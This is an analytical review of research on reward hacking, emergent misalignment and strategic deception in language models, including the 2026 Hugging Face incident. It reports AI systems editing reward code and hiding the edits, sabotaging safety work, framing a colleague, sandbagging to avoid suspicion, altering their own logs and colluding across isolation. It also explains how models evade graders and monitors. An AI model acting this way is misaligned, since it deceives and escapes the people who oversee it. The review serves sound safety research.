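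A co-author of the paper replied in the comments and agreed with some of the criticism. They said that the term "coherence" had caused confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing had overstated the results' implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They still consider the result for longer tasks their most robust finding, and the criticism of the paper's terms and conclusions mostly doesn't affect that result.

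Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with answer keys or tests that they believed matched the intended goal. They worry that if the reward is badly specified, the resulting bias would come to dominate the error as models improve, because other errors shrink. Rewards based on human ratings are badly specified in this way when raters share biases.

The medical example has only two possible answers, so error-incoherence under squared error equals the model's chance of giving the right answer. At the weakest penalty in the earlier table, training cut that chance from 60% to 5%, so almost all of the remaining error was consistent. Asking the model again would usually produce the same wrong answer.

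The study also compared models' answers with known solutions, not with human judgments, so it doesn't measure how many errors raters would miss. Scattered errors are not necessarily easier to spot, because a rater who sees a single answer can't tell whether the model would answer differently on another attempt.

### How raters do on harder tasks

The direct evidence on raters is thinner. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) describes a study by Zhou and colleagues of three model families, GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM. Models adapted to follow instructions were right more often than the others, but they declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. People overlooked some of the errors, particularly on difficult questions. The crowdworkers described earlier similarly did worse on the less obvious misconceptions.

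Smaller mistakes are also easier to miss. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. They caught 55% of four-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 29% of two-point errors. They also wrongly rejected 10% of the correct ratings.

This could make raters look worse as models improve, even if the raters don't change. Suppose a model makes equal numbers of two-, three- and four-point errors. Experts with these detection rates would catch about 42% of them. If the next model makes only the two-point errors, they would catch 29%. The number of undetected errors would still fall by more than half, so a higher miss rate isn't always a worse result. In other fields, however, a small error can have large consequences.

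Fluent writing also makes errors harder to catch. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a qualitative study, found that evaluators had trouble detecting logical contradictions and subtle bias in well-structured answers, and often filled in the gaps themselves. Their scores stayed mostly positive even when the content was biased, contradictory or outdated.

In these studies, people missed more errors when the errors were subtle or the questions were hard. But none of the studies followed the same kind of rater, with the same time and tools, across several generations of models and increasingly difficult tasks. Without that measurement, a defender of the defect view has to support the third premise with an assumption about the work people will give to better models.

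To see how much depends on that assumption, return to the older model, which left 4 undetected mistakes in every 100 answers. Suppose its successor is wrong on 5% of the same tasks and raters still miss only 20% of those mistakes. That leaves one undetected mistake per 100 answers, a large improvement. Now suppose that a fifth of the successor's work consists of harder tasks, on which it is wrong 30% of the time and raters miss 60% of the mistakes. The overall rate is then

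0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 18% = 4.4%

which is slightly worse than before, although the new model is better at everything the old one did. If AI-assisted critique cut the share missed on the harder tasks from 60% to 30%, the rate would fall to 2.6%.

Where experts can establish the right answer, a developer can measure these rates. The same raters could judge each new model's answers at several levels of difficulty, with some errors planted, and the developer could track whether the number of errors they miss rises or falls. For work that no one can yet check, the defect view depends on the assumption that detection will keep pace as it does on checkable tasks. Some of that work becomes checkable later, when a forecast comes due or another laboratory repeats an experiment. A developer who kept the original ratings could then count the mistakes the raters had approved.

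## Whether learned exploitation spreads to other behaviour

The fourth premise of the defect view is that a habit learned on one task does not spread to others. If this is false, a developer who finds one weakness in a reward also has to look for damage in tasks the reward never covered.

Some of the best-known evidence against the premise comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers now use "emergent misalignment" for any spread from narrow training to wider misconduct.

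### How one exploit could change other conduct

A model that learns a trick for fooling one set of tests will probably try it on similar tasks, where it may also work. But similarity between tasks can't explain why training a model to write insecure code would lead it to give bad medical advice.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation, based on pre-training, as one interpretation of the results. A model trained on much of the internet can imitate many kinds of character, and in that text people who cheat often do other bad things too. Training that makes cheating more likely may therefore strengthen a character that also does those other things.

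A rough calculation shows the idea. Suppose the starting model acts as an ordinary assistant 99% of the time and as an unscrupulous one 1% of the time. The ordinary assistant exploits a faulty test in 1% of cases and the unscrupulous one in 90%. If an answer exploits the test, the chance that it came from the unscrupulous assistant is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 48%

Rewarding that answer would strengthen the unscrupulous character almost half the time, and the character could then appear in other tasks, although real networks are not divided this neatly into characters.

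To test whether exploitation spreads, an experimenter needs a second model that goes through the same training with the loophole closed. Otherwise any change might come from the training in general. If misconduct rises from 2% to 6% in the model that learned the exploit and from 2% to 5% in the matched model, the exploit accounts for only one percentage point of the four-point rise. Some of the test tasks must also be unlike the training tasks, or the results may only show the model reusing the exploit it learned.

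### From flattery to tampering

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether flattery could lead to something worse. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, trained a model on a series of increasingly serious exploits. It first earned reward for agreeing with a user's politics, then for flattery in tasks where it could use tools, and later for altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. The final task, which was not part of the training, gave the model access to the code that calculated its reward.

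The model rewrote that code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or 0.14%. In seven of these it also changed the tests that could have revealed the edit. A comparison model without the training never tampered with its reward in 100,000 attempts. Retraining the model to behave well on the early tasks reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it.

These rates are very low, and the researchers had designed the tasks to reward misconduct. The model had also practised falsifying a checklist before it reached the final task, so the experiment does not show that flattery alone leads to tampering. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, as the first sign that the fourth premise might not hold completely.

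### Anthropic's study of production training

Much stronger evidence came in November 2025, when MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They used programming tasks from the company's training, chosen because a model could cheat on them. They described the exploits in advance to make sure the model would find them, either in the system prompt or in synthetic documents written to resemble ordinary training text. One exploit ended the program before any test could fail. Another returned an object that registered as equal to whatever the test expected.

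As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse on tests unrelated to getting code to pass. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, it reasoned privately about hiding those goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It also cooperated with people who had harmful aims.

Ordinary safety training removed only part of the misbehaviour. After RLHF on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style evaluations but still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. Safety training on a wider variety of prompts and preventing the model from exploiting the tests both worked better.

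Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with other kinds of training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On ordinary questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When they asked the model to format its answers like Python code, the rate was 22.3% with only 20% insecure code in the training data. The result was similar when they trained the model on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 good conversations. It scored well on ordinary questions but still misbehaved when the prompt resembled code.

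The cue can be slight. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip.

A test of whether learned exploitation spreads has to include unfamiliar tasks both with and without some reminder of the training. A developer who trains on good conversations and then tests only conversations could wrongly conclude that the problem has gone.

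### Attempts to repeat the result

Anthropic's models and training tasks are private, so outsiders have had to rebuild the experiment. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, did this at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. When the system prompt described the exploits, all four learned to use them under most training settings. Exploitation spread to other misconduct much less consistently. Among the most misaligned models trained this way, misconduct averaged between 4.0% and 6.4% across six tests.

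Most of the increase came from one test. It gave the model a chance to frame a human colleague for breaking the rules, which would lead the firm to give the AI system a larger role. A 7-billion-parameter model that had learned about the exploits from synthetic documents framed the colleague 65% of the time. Its average was 12.8% over all six tests, but 2.4% over the other five. The matched model, trained with the exploits disabled, had also become slightly more prone to misconduct, so the researchers were less sure how much of the rise came from cheating.

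The documents increased misconduct in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning, whereas Anthropic had reported no such effect from its own documents.

A later replication found a clearer effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that the model could pass only by cheating. They ran each version four or five times and used a repaired set of the same problems as a control. Misconduct rose as the model began to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

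Learned exploitation does spread to other behaviour, but how far depends on the model and on training details that nobody fully understands. Studies that find no spread are also less likely to be published. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as "highly generalizable" and argues that in large models it is no longer a collection of local bugs. That is a fair reading of Anthropic's results, but too strong for the mixed results from open models.

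### Inoculation prompting

One remedy in Anthropic's study, inoculation prompting, gives the model permission to cheat during training. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that allows or requests the exploit, then removes it when the model goes into use. The reward stays the same and the model still learns to exploit it, but it no longer has to disobey instructions to do so.

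In the rough calculation above, permission changes how often an ordinary assistant would exploit the test:

| Training prompt | Ordinary assistant exploits the test | Chance that an exploit came from the unscrupulous assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the exploit | 1% | 48% |
| Weak permission | 10% | 8% |
| Explicit request | 90% | 1% |

If anyone would exploit the test, exploiting it is not evidence of character, so rewarding the exploit does not change the balance between the two characters.

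Experiments with supervised fine-tuning fit this account. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that instructions that produced more of the bad behaviour before training usually worked better as inoculation. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, they could not make this comparison because the starting model did not follow the instructions.

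Anthropic reported that inoculation cut the spread by 75% to 90%, although the model still exploited the tests more than 99% of the time during training. In Jose and Stastny's replication, inoculated models scored about the same on misconduct as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues did not see this benefit. They did one training run for each of six instructions, and inoculated models showed the most misconduct on two of the misconduct tests. When a reader asked how to interpret this, they agreed that the low rates and wide margins of error made it hard to conclude much.

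Developers have already used the method, although the question is not settled. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used it in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

Inoculation sometimes also keeps the model from using the exploit in deployment. *Countdown-Code* reports that two small models exploited a loophole almost every time when the training instruction was present and almost never when it was removed. Developers can't count on this, because the model has still learned how to cheat.

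### What inoculation leaves behind

If the model learns to associate misconduct with the inoculation prompt, a user who types the prompt may bring the misconduct back. Africa and Holmes tested this on models trained on harmful advice with an English inoculation prompt. In the comparisons that could show an effect, typing the prompt or a close variant made 12% to 32% of answers misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless instructions with a similar form could also trigger the misconduct, even when they meant the opposite of the prompt. The problem shrank but did not disappear when models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the method.

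Some of the evidence on this point is favourable. In the reinforcement learning experiments of *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), adding a set of instructions to every test prompt made misconduct rise steeply in models without inoculation, but barely changed it in models that had received inoculation prompts.

Africa and Holmes propose replacing the English prompt with a new token that users cannot type, and deleting the token before release. On one task this cut the rate of misconduct under typed prompts from 32% to 0.1%. But the misconduct is still in the model, and an attacker with access to the weights could recover part of it in two of the three models tested.

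Jose and Stastny tried to give a model permission to reward hack before reinforcement learning began. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix faults. The model then described reward hacking favourably, defended it in debate and approved of its own exploits. But after it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not been trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misconduct, which the training was meant to break. Different documents, or far more of them, might work better.

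This failure matters for anyone who tests a repair by asking the model about it, because the model's stated opinion had changed as intended but its later behaviour moved in the opposite direction.

The experiments refute the fourth premise as a general rule. A fault in the grading of programming tasks can affect how a model treats people who have nothing to do with programming, so the fault is not bounded. The experiments also support the claim that it is correctable, because adding a sentence or two to the training prompt often prevents most of the spread and takes almost no effort. Someone who holds the precursor view can answer that a developer has to know about an exploit to write the sentence, which Wichers and colleagues list among the method's limitations. A general permission to do whatever passes the tests may cover exploits that nobody has identified, but in some of their experiments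 vaguer instructions worked less well than specific ones.

### From cheating on tests to flattering people

Most of this evidence concerns programs that cheat on automatic tests. There is reason to expect less spread from flattery, because people write about cheating as dishonesty but often treat flattery as a weakness or as good manners. Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that an ordinary assistant already flatters users 40% of the time and an unscrupulous one 90%. A flattering answer then has only a 2% chance of coming from the unscrupulous assistant, so rewarding it should do little to strengthen that character.

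The most direct test fits this expectation. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on sycophantic answers and then measured truthfulness, compliance with harmful requests, answers to open-ended questions and willingness to lie. Misconduct rose by less than five percentage points. Similarly, the model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings gave some of those users dangerous advice, but its scores on public toxicity tests hardly changed.

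In three of the four models that Baek and colleagues tested, flattery training also significantly improved the model's ability to tell whether a prompt was written in the style of an AI researcher, which they used as a sign that the model was being tested. The fourth model improved too, but that could be chance. A model that has learned to please people may pay more attention to who they are, which could make later tests less reliable even if its behaviour elsewhere stays the same.

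The remedy also carries over less well. Wichers and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic conversations in which the user was always right and the assistant always said so. The model learned to agree even with users who were wrong, the danger Bhattacharjee and colleagues had seen in accurate preference data. Telling the model during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this false agreement. Changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective, and most instructions to praise the user did not help.

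Africa and Holmes compared the two faults in larger models. The first three rows give a score for gaming a metric, from 0 to 100, and the last two give the share of users' wrong answers that the model affirmed. All figures are for prompts that did not ask for the bad behaviour.

| Fault and model | No inoculation | English prompt | Removable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a metric, Qwen | 78.4 | 16.9 | 15.4 |
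| Gaming a metric, Gemma | 80.7 | 17.7 | 15.3 |
| Gaming a metric, OLMo | 44.2 | 31.3 | 18.6 |
| Affirming wrong answers, Qwen | 29.8% | 17.7% | 27.4% |
| Affirming wrong answers, OLMo | 14.9% | 14.7% | 18.1% |

Inoculation greatly reduced metric gaming in two models and reduced it somewhat in the third. The English prompt reduced false agreement in one model but not in the other, which had learned little sycophancy in the first place.

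Rater exploitation also includes behaviour much closer to cheating than flattery is, such as inventing statistics or hiding an error message to make a failed task look finished. An honest assistant would rarely do either, so by the same reasoning, rewarding them could strengthen an unscrupulous character more than rewarding flattery would. None of these experiments tested this with human ratings. A developer could test it by training one model on ordinary raters' judgments and a matched model on the same comparisons after experts had corrected them. Both models would then get programming tasks with a loophole and access to their own tests.

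## Whether misleading without intent is less dangerous than deception

Three different models could give the patient in the medical example a figure of 90% for his chance of having the disease. A mistaken model has learned the wrong answer, and nothing in its internal activity marks the figure as false. A habitual model has the correct answer, about 8%, but gives 90% because training reinforced answers of that kind. A strategic model also has the correct answer, but gives 90% because it expects raters to approve and so leave it uncorrected. It would answer 8% if it expected an expert to check.

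The fifth premise of the defect view is that the behaviour has no strategic intent. This rules out a model that misleads strategically but not one that misleads out of habit, although many people would call a model a liar if it gave an answer it had the information to correct.

The patient is equally misinformed in all three cases. The cases differ in how much a developer can learn by checking the model's answers, and in whether a repair that works during checks also works afterwards.

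### How to tell the models apart

A developer can read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, train a probe on its internal activity, or vary the signs that somebody is watching. In the ideal case, the results would look like this:

| | Written reasoning | Internal probe | Behaviour when nobody seems to be checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken model | Arrives at 90% | Finds no sign of 8% | Unchanged |
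| Habitual model | May reach 8%, then drop it | Finds 8% | Unchanged |
| Strategic model | May discuss raters or retraining | Finds 8%, and perhaps signs that the model is tracking its raters | Gets worse |

Each method can fail. Models do not always write down what affects their behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether two unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3 catered to their grader, the automated process that scores their work. The models wrote about what the grader would reward in 30 to 32% of attempts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%, so in at least 7% of attempts they took such actions without mentioning the grader's preferences in their reasoning.

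A model's reasoning is hard to interpret when it mentions reward. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner points out in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* that a model might write about getting a higher reward as a loose way of saying it should do well. It might also be imitating what it has read about AI systems, seeking reward to reach some other goal, or pursuing reward for its own sake.

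Probes can help distinguish a mistaken model from a habitual one. When Bottman and Oblomkov's model stopped giving the right verdict on logic puzzles, a probe could still identify the right verdict, which is consistent with a habitual model. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it when writing an answer. A probe that finds nothing is also weak evidence, since it may have tested for the wrong pattern.

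Changing the internal activity and seeing whether the behaviour changes is more informative. Højmark and colleagues cite a result of this kind from Anthropic, in which suppressing Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. The model also internally distinguished training tasks that were easier to exploit from those that were harder. In an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. Awareness alone proves little, because a model can know it is being graded and still answer honestly.

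Varying the signs of oversight may not distinguish a strategic model from a habitual one, even though it seems the most direct test, because a habit can also depend on a cue. The model that Dubiński and colleagues trained on poisonous fish recipes misbehaved when a user mentioned a fishing trip, and it needed no plan to do so. If training had rewarded extra care whenever a prompt looked like a test, a habitual model would behave better in tests too.

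A strategic model could also recognise the experiment and behave well throughout. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models recognising tests. When a prompt set a grader's preference against the user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user. An o3 version also sided with the user, which looked like loyalty, but its written reasoning was that graders would reward that choice.

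### The argument that reward is not the goal

In the reinforcement learning methods commonly used on language models, the training program uses the reward to adjust the model's parameters. For these methods, Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) rejects the assumption, made in some accounts of how models become deceptive, that a model wants reward and will deceive people to get more.

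The model never receives a reward during training. Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022) compares training to telling a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do. After enough generations, the dogs will sit on command, although none has ever been given a treat.

Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If a developer rewards a robot for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens its ability to recognise trash and its tendency to pick it up. Training strengthens its tendency to seek reward only if the robot was already choosing actions to get reward.

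One objection is that training selects for models that earn a lot of reward, so it should produce models that pursue it. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that have fitness as their goal. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward during training. In the medical example, approval would equally reinforce tendencies to give the answer most people expect, to sound precise and reassuring, or to work out what the rater will approve, because all three produce the same answer and earn the same reward.

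Ringer applies this to human ratings by separating two problems that people often merge. Raters can approve bad behaviour by mistake, and training will then reinforce it whether or not the model has goals. Training might also produce a model that pursues some internal goal closely linked to approval, and such a model could have a reason to deceive. Ringer had thought Cotra's "playing the training game" was certain to happen, but came to think it could happen only after training had made the model goal-directed.

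This is the best theoretical argument for the fifth premise, but it has two gaps, and Turner's 2022 essay acknowledges both. One is that he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pre-trained language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and AI systems that cheat, so reinforcement learning can strengthen ideas about reward that are already there. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously from reinforcement learning.

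The other gap concerns the breadth of training. Suppose a model trains on 100 equally common kinds of task. A trick that works on only one of them can earn reward in at most 1% of episodes, but a habit of working out what the grader checks could help in all of them. Cotra imagines a company that would create these conditions by training one model on a wide variety of tasks. Turner adds that such training also selects for doing the tasks themselves, so breadth makes a focus on the grader possible but not inevitable.

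### Whether capable models learn to follow the grader

In 2025, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argued that recent models often reason about their evaluation and knowingly take unwanted actions to score well. Turner replied that nearly all the known cases involve unintended ways of completing a task, such as writing the expected test results into a program. A model can do that without caring about the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study by Højmark and colleagues, makes a similar distinction. A model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped may be following a narrow habit without reasoning about the grader.

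To find out whether a model follows its grader, Højmark and colleagues changed what it believed the grader rewarded. They did not put the false belief in the prompt, where the model might have recognised a test. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain programming style and users preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

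gap = how often the style appears when the grader prefers it − how often it appears when users prefer it

The gap is positive only for a model that puts the grader first. It is zero for a model that ignores both preferences and negative for one that serves users. The two preferences must conflict, because a helpful model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it, as the researchers saw in early trials.

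They checked the method on models trained to please a known party, and on short programming tasks it identified the right party each time. For one programming style, the gap was 33 points in an open model and 86 points in a version that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack.

One o3 training run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across several versions saved during that run, the models' preference for the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership tended to rise as training progressed, averaged over 14 programming evaluations. Preferences among the other parties changed much less.

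Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it could not finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
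| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A fixed habit of breaking promises cannot explain the last row, since the two copies differed only in what the documents said about the grader and OpenAI's leadership. The late version's honesty depended on what it believed would be rewarded. This meets much of the definition of strategic intent, but doesn't show that the model was trying to avoid correction. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might seek approval as an end in itself or to protect some other goal, and their method can't distinguish between the two.

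The result applies to unreleased versions without safety training, on tasks that forced a choice. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so nearly all of the difference came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty, and learning the opposite changed little.

The experiment does not directly refute Turner. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In the honesty test, the grader rewarded completing the task, so the model never faced that choice. It came closer to facing it in an example where a user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones. A late version of the model answered 4. The researchers picked this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

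Turner's account of how reward works is compatible with all of this, because training may have strengthened computations that take the grader into account. But the experiment weakens the reassurance people might draw from his account. Models can also read about graders, and the o3 versions opened grading scripts or searched for them in up to a third of attempts on some tests. Ringer is therefore too hasty in arguing that a model never sees the reward and so cannot learn the goal of getting it.

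If a model follows its grader's preferences, some ordinary repairs stop working. Moving the coin corrected the video-game agent in Davis's dialogue because running right no longer guaranteed a reward. A developer can't separate the grader from the reward like this, because whatever the developer decides to reward becomes the grader's new preference, and the model follows it. The model will then behave as intended where it expects a good grader, but that behavior is little evidence of what it will do where it expects a poor grader or none.

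### What a sample of checked answers can reveal

Suppose that 1% of a model's answers contain a certain fault, and the developer checks 300 answers chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one case is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × s)³⁰⁰

where *s* is the share of the model's usual faults that both occur during checks and get noticed.

| Situation | Faults visible to checkers | Chance of finding one in 300 answers | Answers needed for a 95% chance |
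|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers recognise every case | 1% of answers | 95% | About 300 |
| Checkers recognise one case in ten | 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| Model behaves well whenever it detects a check, and detects them all | 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

If a model misleads by mistake or out of habit, the developer can make up for weak checkers by checking ten times as many answers, and can find out how weak the checkers are by planting known errors. If the model is strategic and recognises every check, the extra answers checked will all be good, and the developer will gain unjustified confidence in the model.

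However, perfect recognition is a strong assumption. If the model recognises only nine checks in ten and otherwise behaves as usual, the visible rate is 0.1% and the chance of finding a fault returns to 26%. The developer can also check answers from ordinary use, selecting them after the model has written them. The model then cannot tell from the conversation which answers will be checked, so it can only behave well whenever a check is possible by behaving well all the time.

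A deceptive model can then misbehave only where the checkers would not notice. A model without intent can also come to make only errors that checkers miss. Suppose a model is wrong in 1% of its answers, checkers recognise one fault in ten, and training removes exactly the faults they recognise. The model is still wrong in 0.9% of its answers, but the checkers can no longer find any of the errors. The booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained changed in this way when their filter stopped its lies about bookings but often missed its subtler manipulation.

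A model that misleads by mistake leaves faulty answers in the developer's records, and a better checker may recognise them later. But if a strategic model behaved well during every check, the records of those checks contain no faults.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

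Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete by the permitted route. They found another way to produce the required answers, but believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained improperly. OpenAI had not included such a check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers. Instead, they looked for ways to fool the scorer, and the attack grew out of that effort. An AI system classified 100 agents that joined at the busiest time as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer (about 60%) or mainly trying to get task solutions or other agents' work (about 30%).

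At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small alterations. In the cases the investigators saw, when agents wrote about altering records, they were reasoning about the automated scorer. They rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by people, and did so only weakly. But the agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and the investigators found none that tried to alert a person.

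These agents often acknowledged that they were breaking the rules, so they were not simply mistaken. Habit alone is also a poor explanation, because they invented new methods to defeat a check they wrongly believed existed. The incident resembles the experiment by Højmark and colleagues but lacks its comparison group. It fits strategic intent towards an automated evaluator, so the fifth premise does not hold for these agents. It fits much less well with a plan to avoid correction by people. The agents were not simply pursuing their own scores either, as some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

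Cotra had warned in 2022 that training on human ratings could lead to an AI takeover. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes her saying that, compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Someone who holds the defect view could answer that the agents were only trying to pass a test. The findings about motives support that answer, but the damage still extended beyond the test.

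The findings also have unusual limits. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the incident, to analyse them. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. METR had recommended that investigations answer both, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026).

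### Other evidence from 2026

METR's earlier review of major AI companies, which The Decoder also describes, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of the agents tried to hide what they had done. The clearest match for the strategic model is a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which Højmark and colleagues cite. The AI gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Neither a mistake nor a simple habit of chasing scores would explain why it gave up part of its score to avoid attention. A single case does not show how common this behaviour is.

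OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra put less incriminating information in its reasoning is harder to interpret. The model may have had less to hide, may have learned to write more briefly, or may have left things out to avoid detection. Astra sometimes evaded monitors when OpenAI told it to, but this is evidence of ability rather than motive. The finding makes these possibilities harder to tell apart, because written reasoning is one of the main sources of evidence.

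The same uncertainty applies to Astra's planned successor. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The report does not establish whether the model exceeded its authority through a misunderstanding, through persistence that training had rewarded, or in pursuit of a goal. But the fault appeared in testing, and a strategic model that recognised the tests would have tried to hide it.

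### Where the absence of intent helps

If a model has no strategic intent, its behaviour in a representative sample is a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. A developer can correct a fault, draw a new sample and trust the result to the extent that the checkers are reliable. Many errors may remain, but the model will not deliberately time them for when people are least able to respond.

These advantages depend on somebody eventually recognising the errors. The Hugging Face investigation gives a small example of what happens when nobody does. One agent had submitted harmful code with a description that made it look harmless. The AI system that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second AI system, which the investigators had review the episode, suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh. The investigators saw no sign that either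 system was lying. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* (2026).

Here the investigators knew enough to notice the problem. If people relied on thousands of such summaries, they could form too favourable a picture of AI systems without any system trying to deceive them. This resembles the slow failure in Christiano's essay, where what people can measure drifts away from what they want.

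Small error rates add up when one piece of work depends on another. If a conclusion depends on ten claims, each with a 1% chance of an unnoticed error, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is wrong. With 100 such claims, the chance is 63%. These figures assume the errors are independent. If every AI analyst is credulous in the same way, the errors will all favour the same conclusion, and comparing one analysis with another won't expose them.

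A slow failure leaves more time for outside evidence to arrive, such as a failed product or an experiment that nobody can repeat. That time is useful only if people can still change course by then. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt had no strong reason to think that the AI systems helping his investigation would sabotage it, but he expects that this will probably change. A credulous system and one protecting other agents could leave the same facts out of their reports, so investigators would need a way to check the transcripts without relying on either system.
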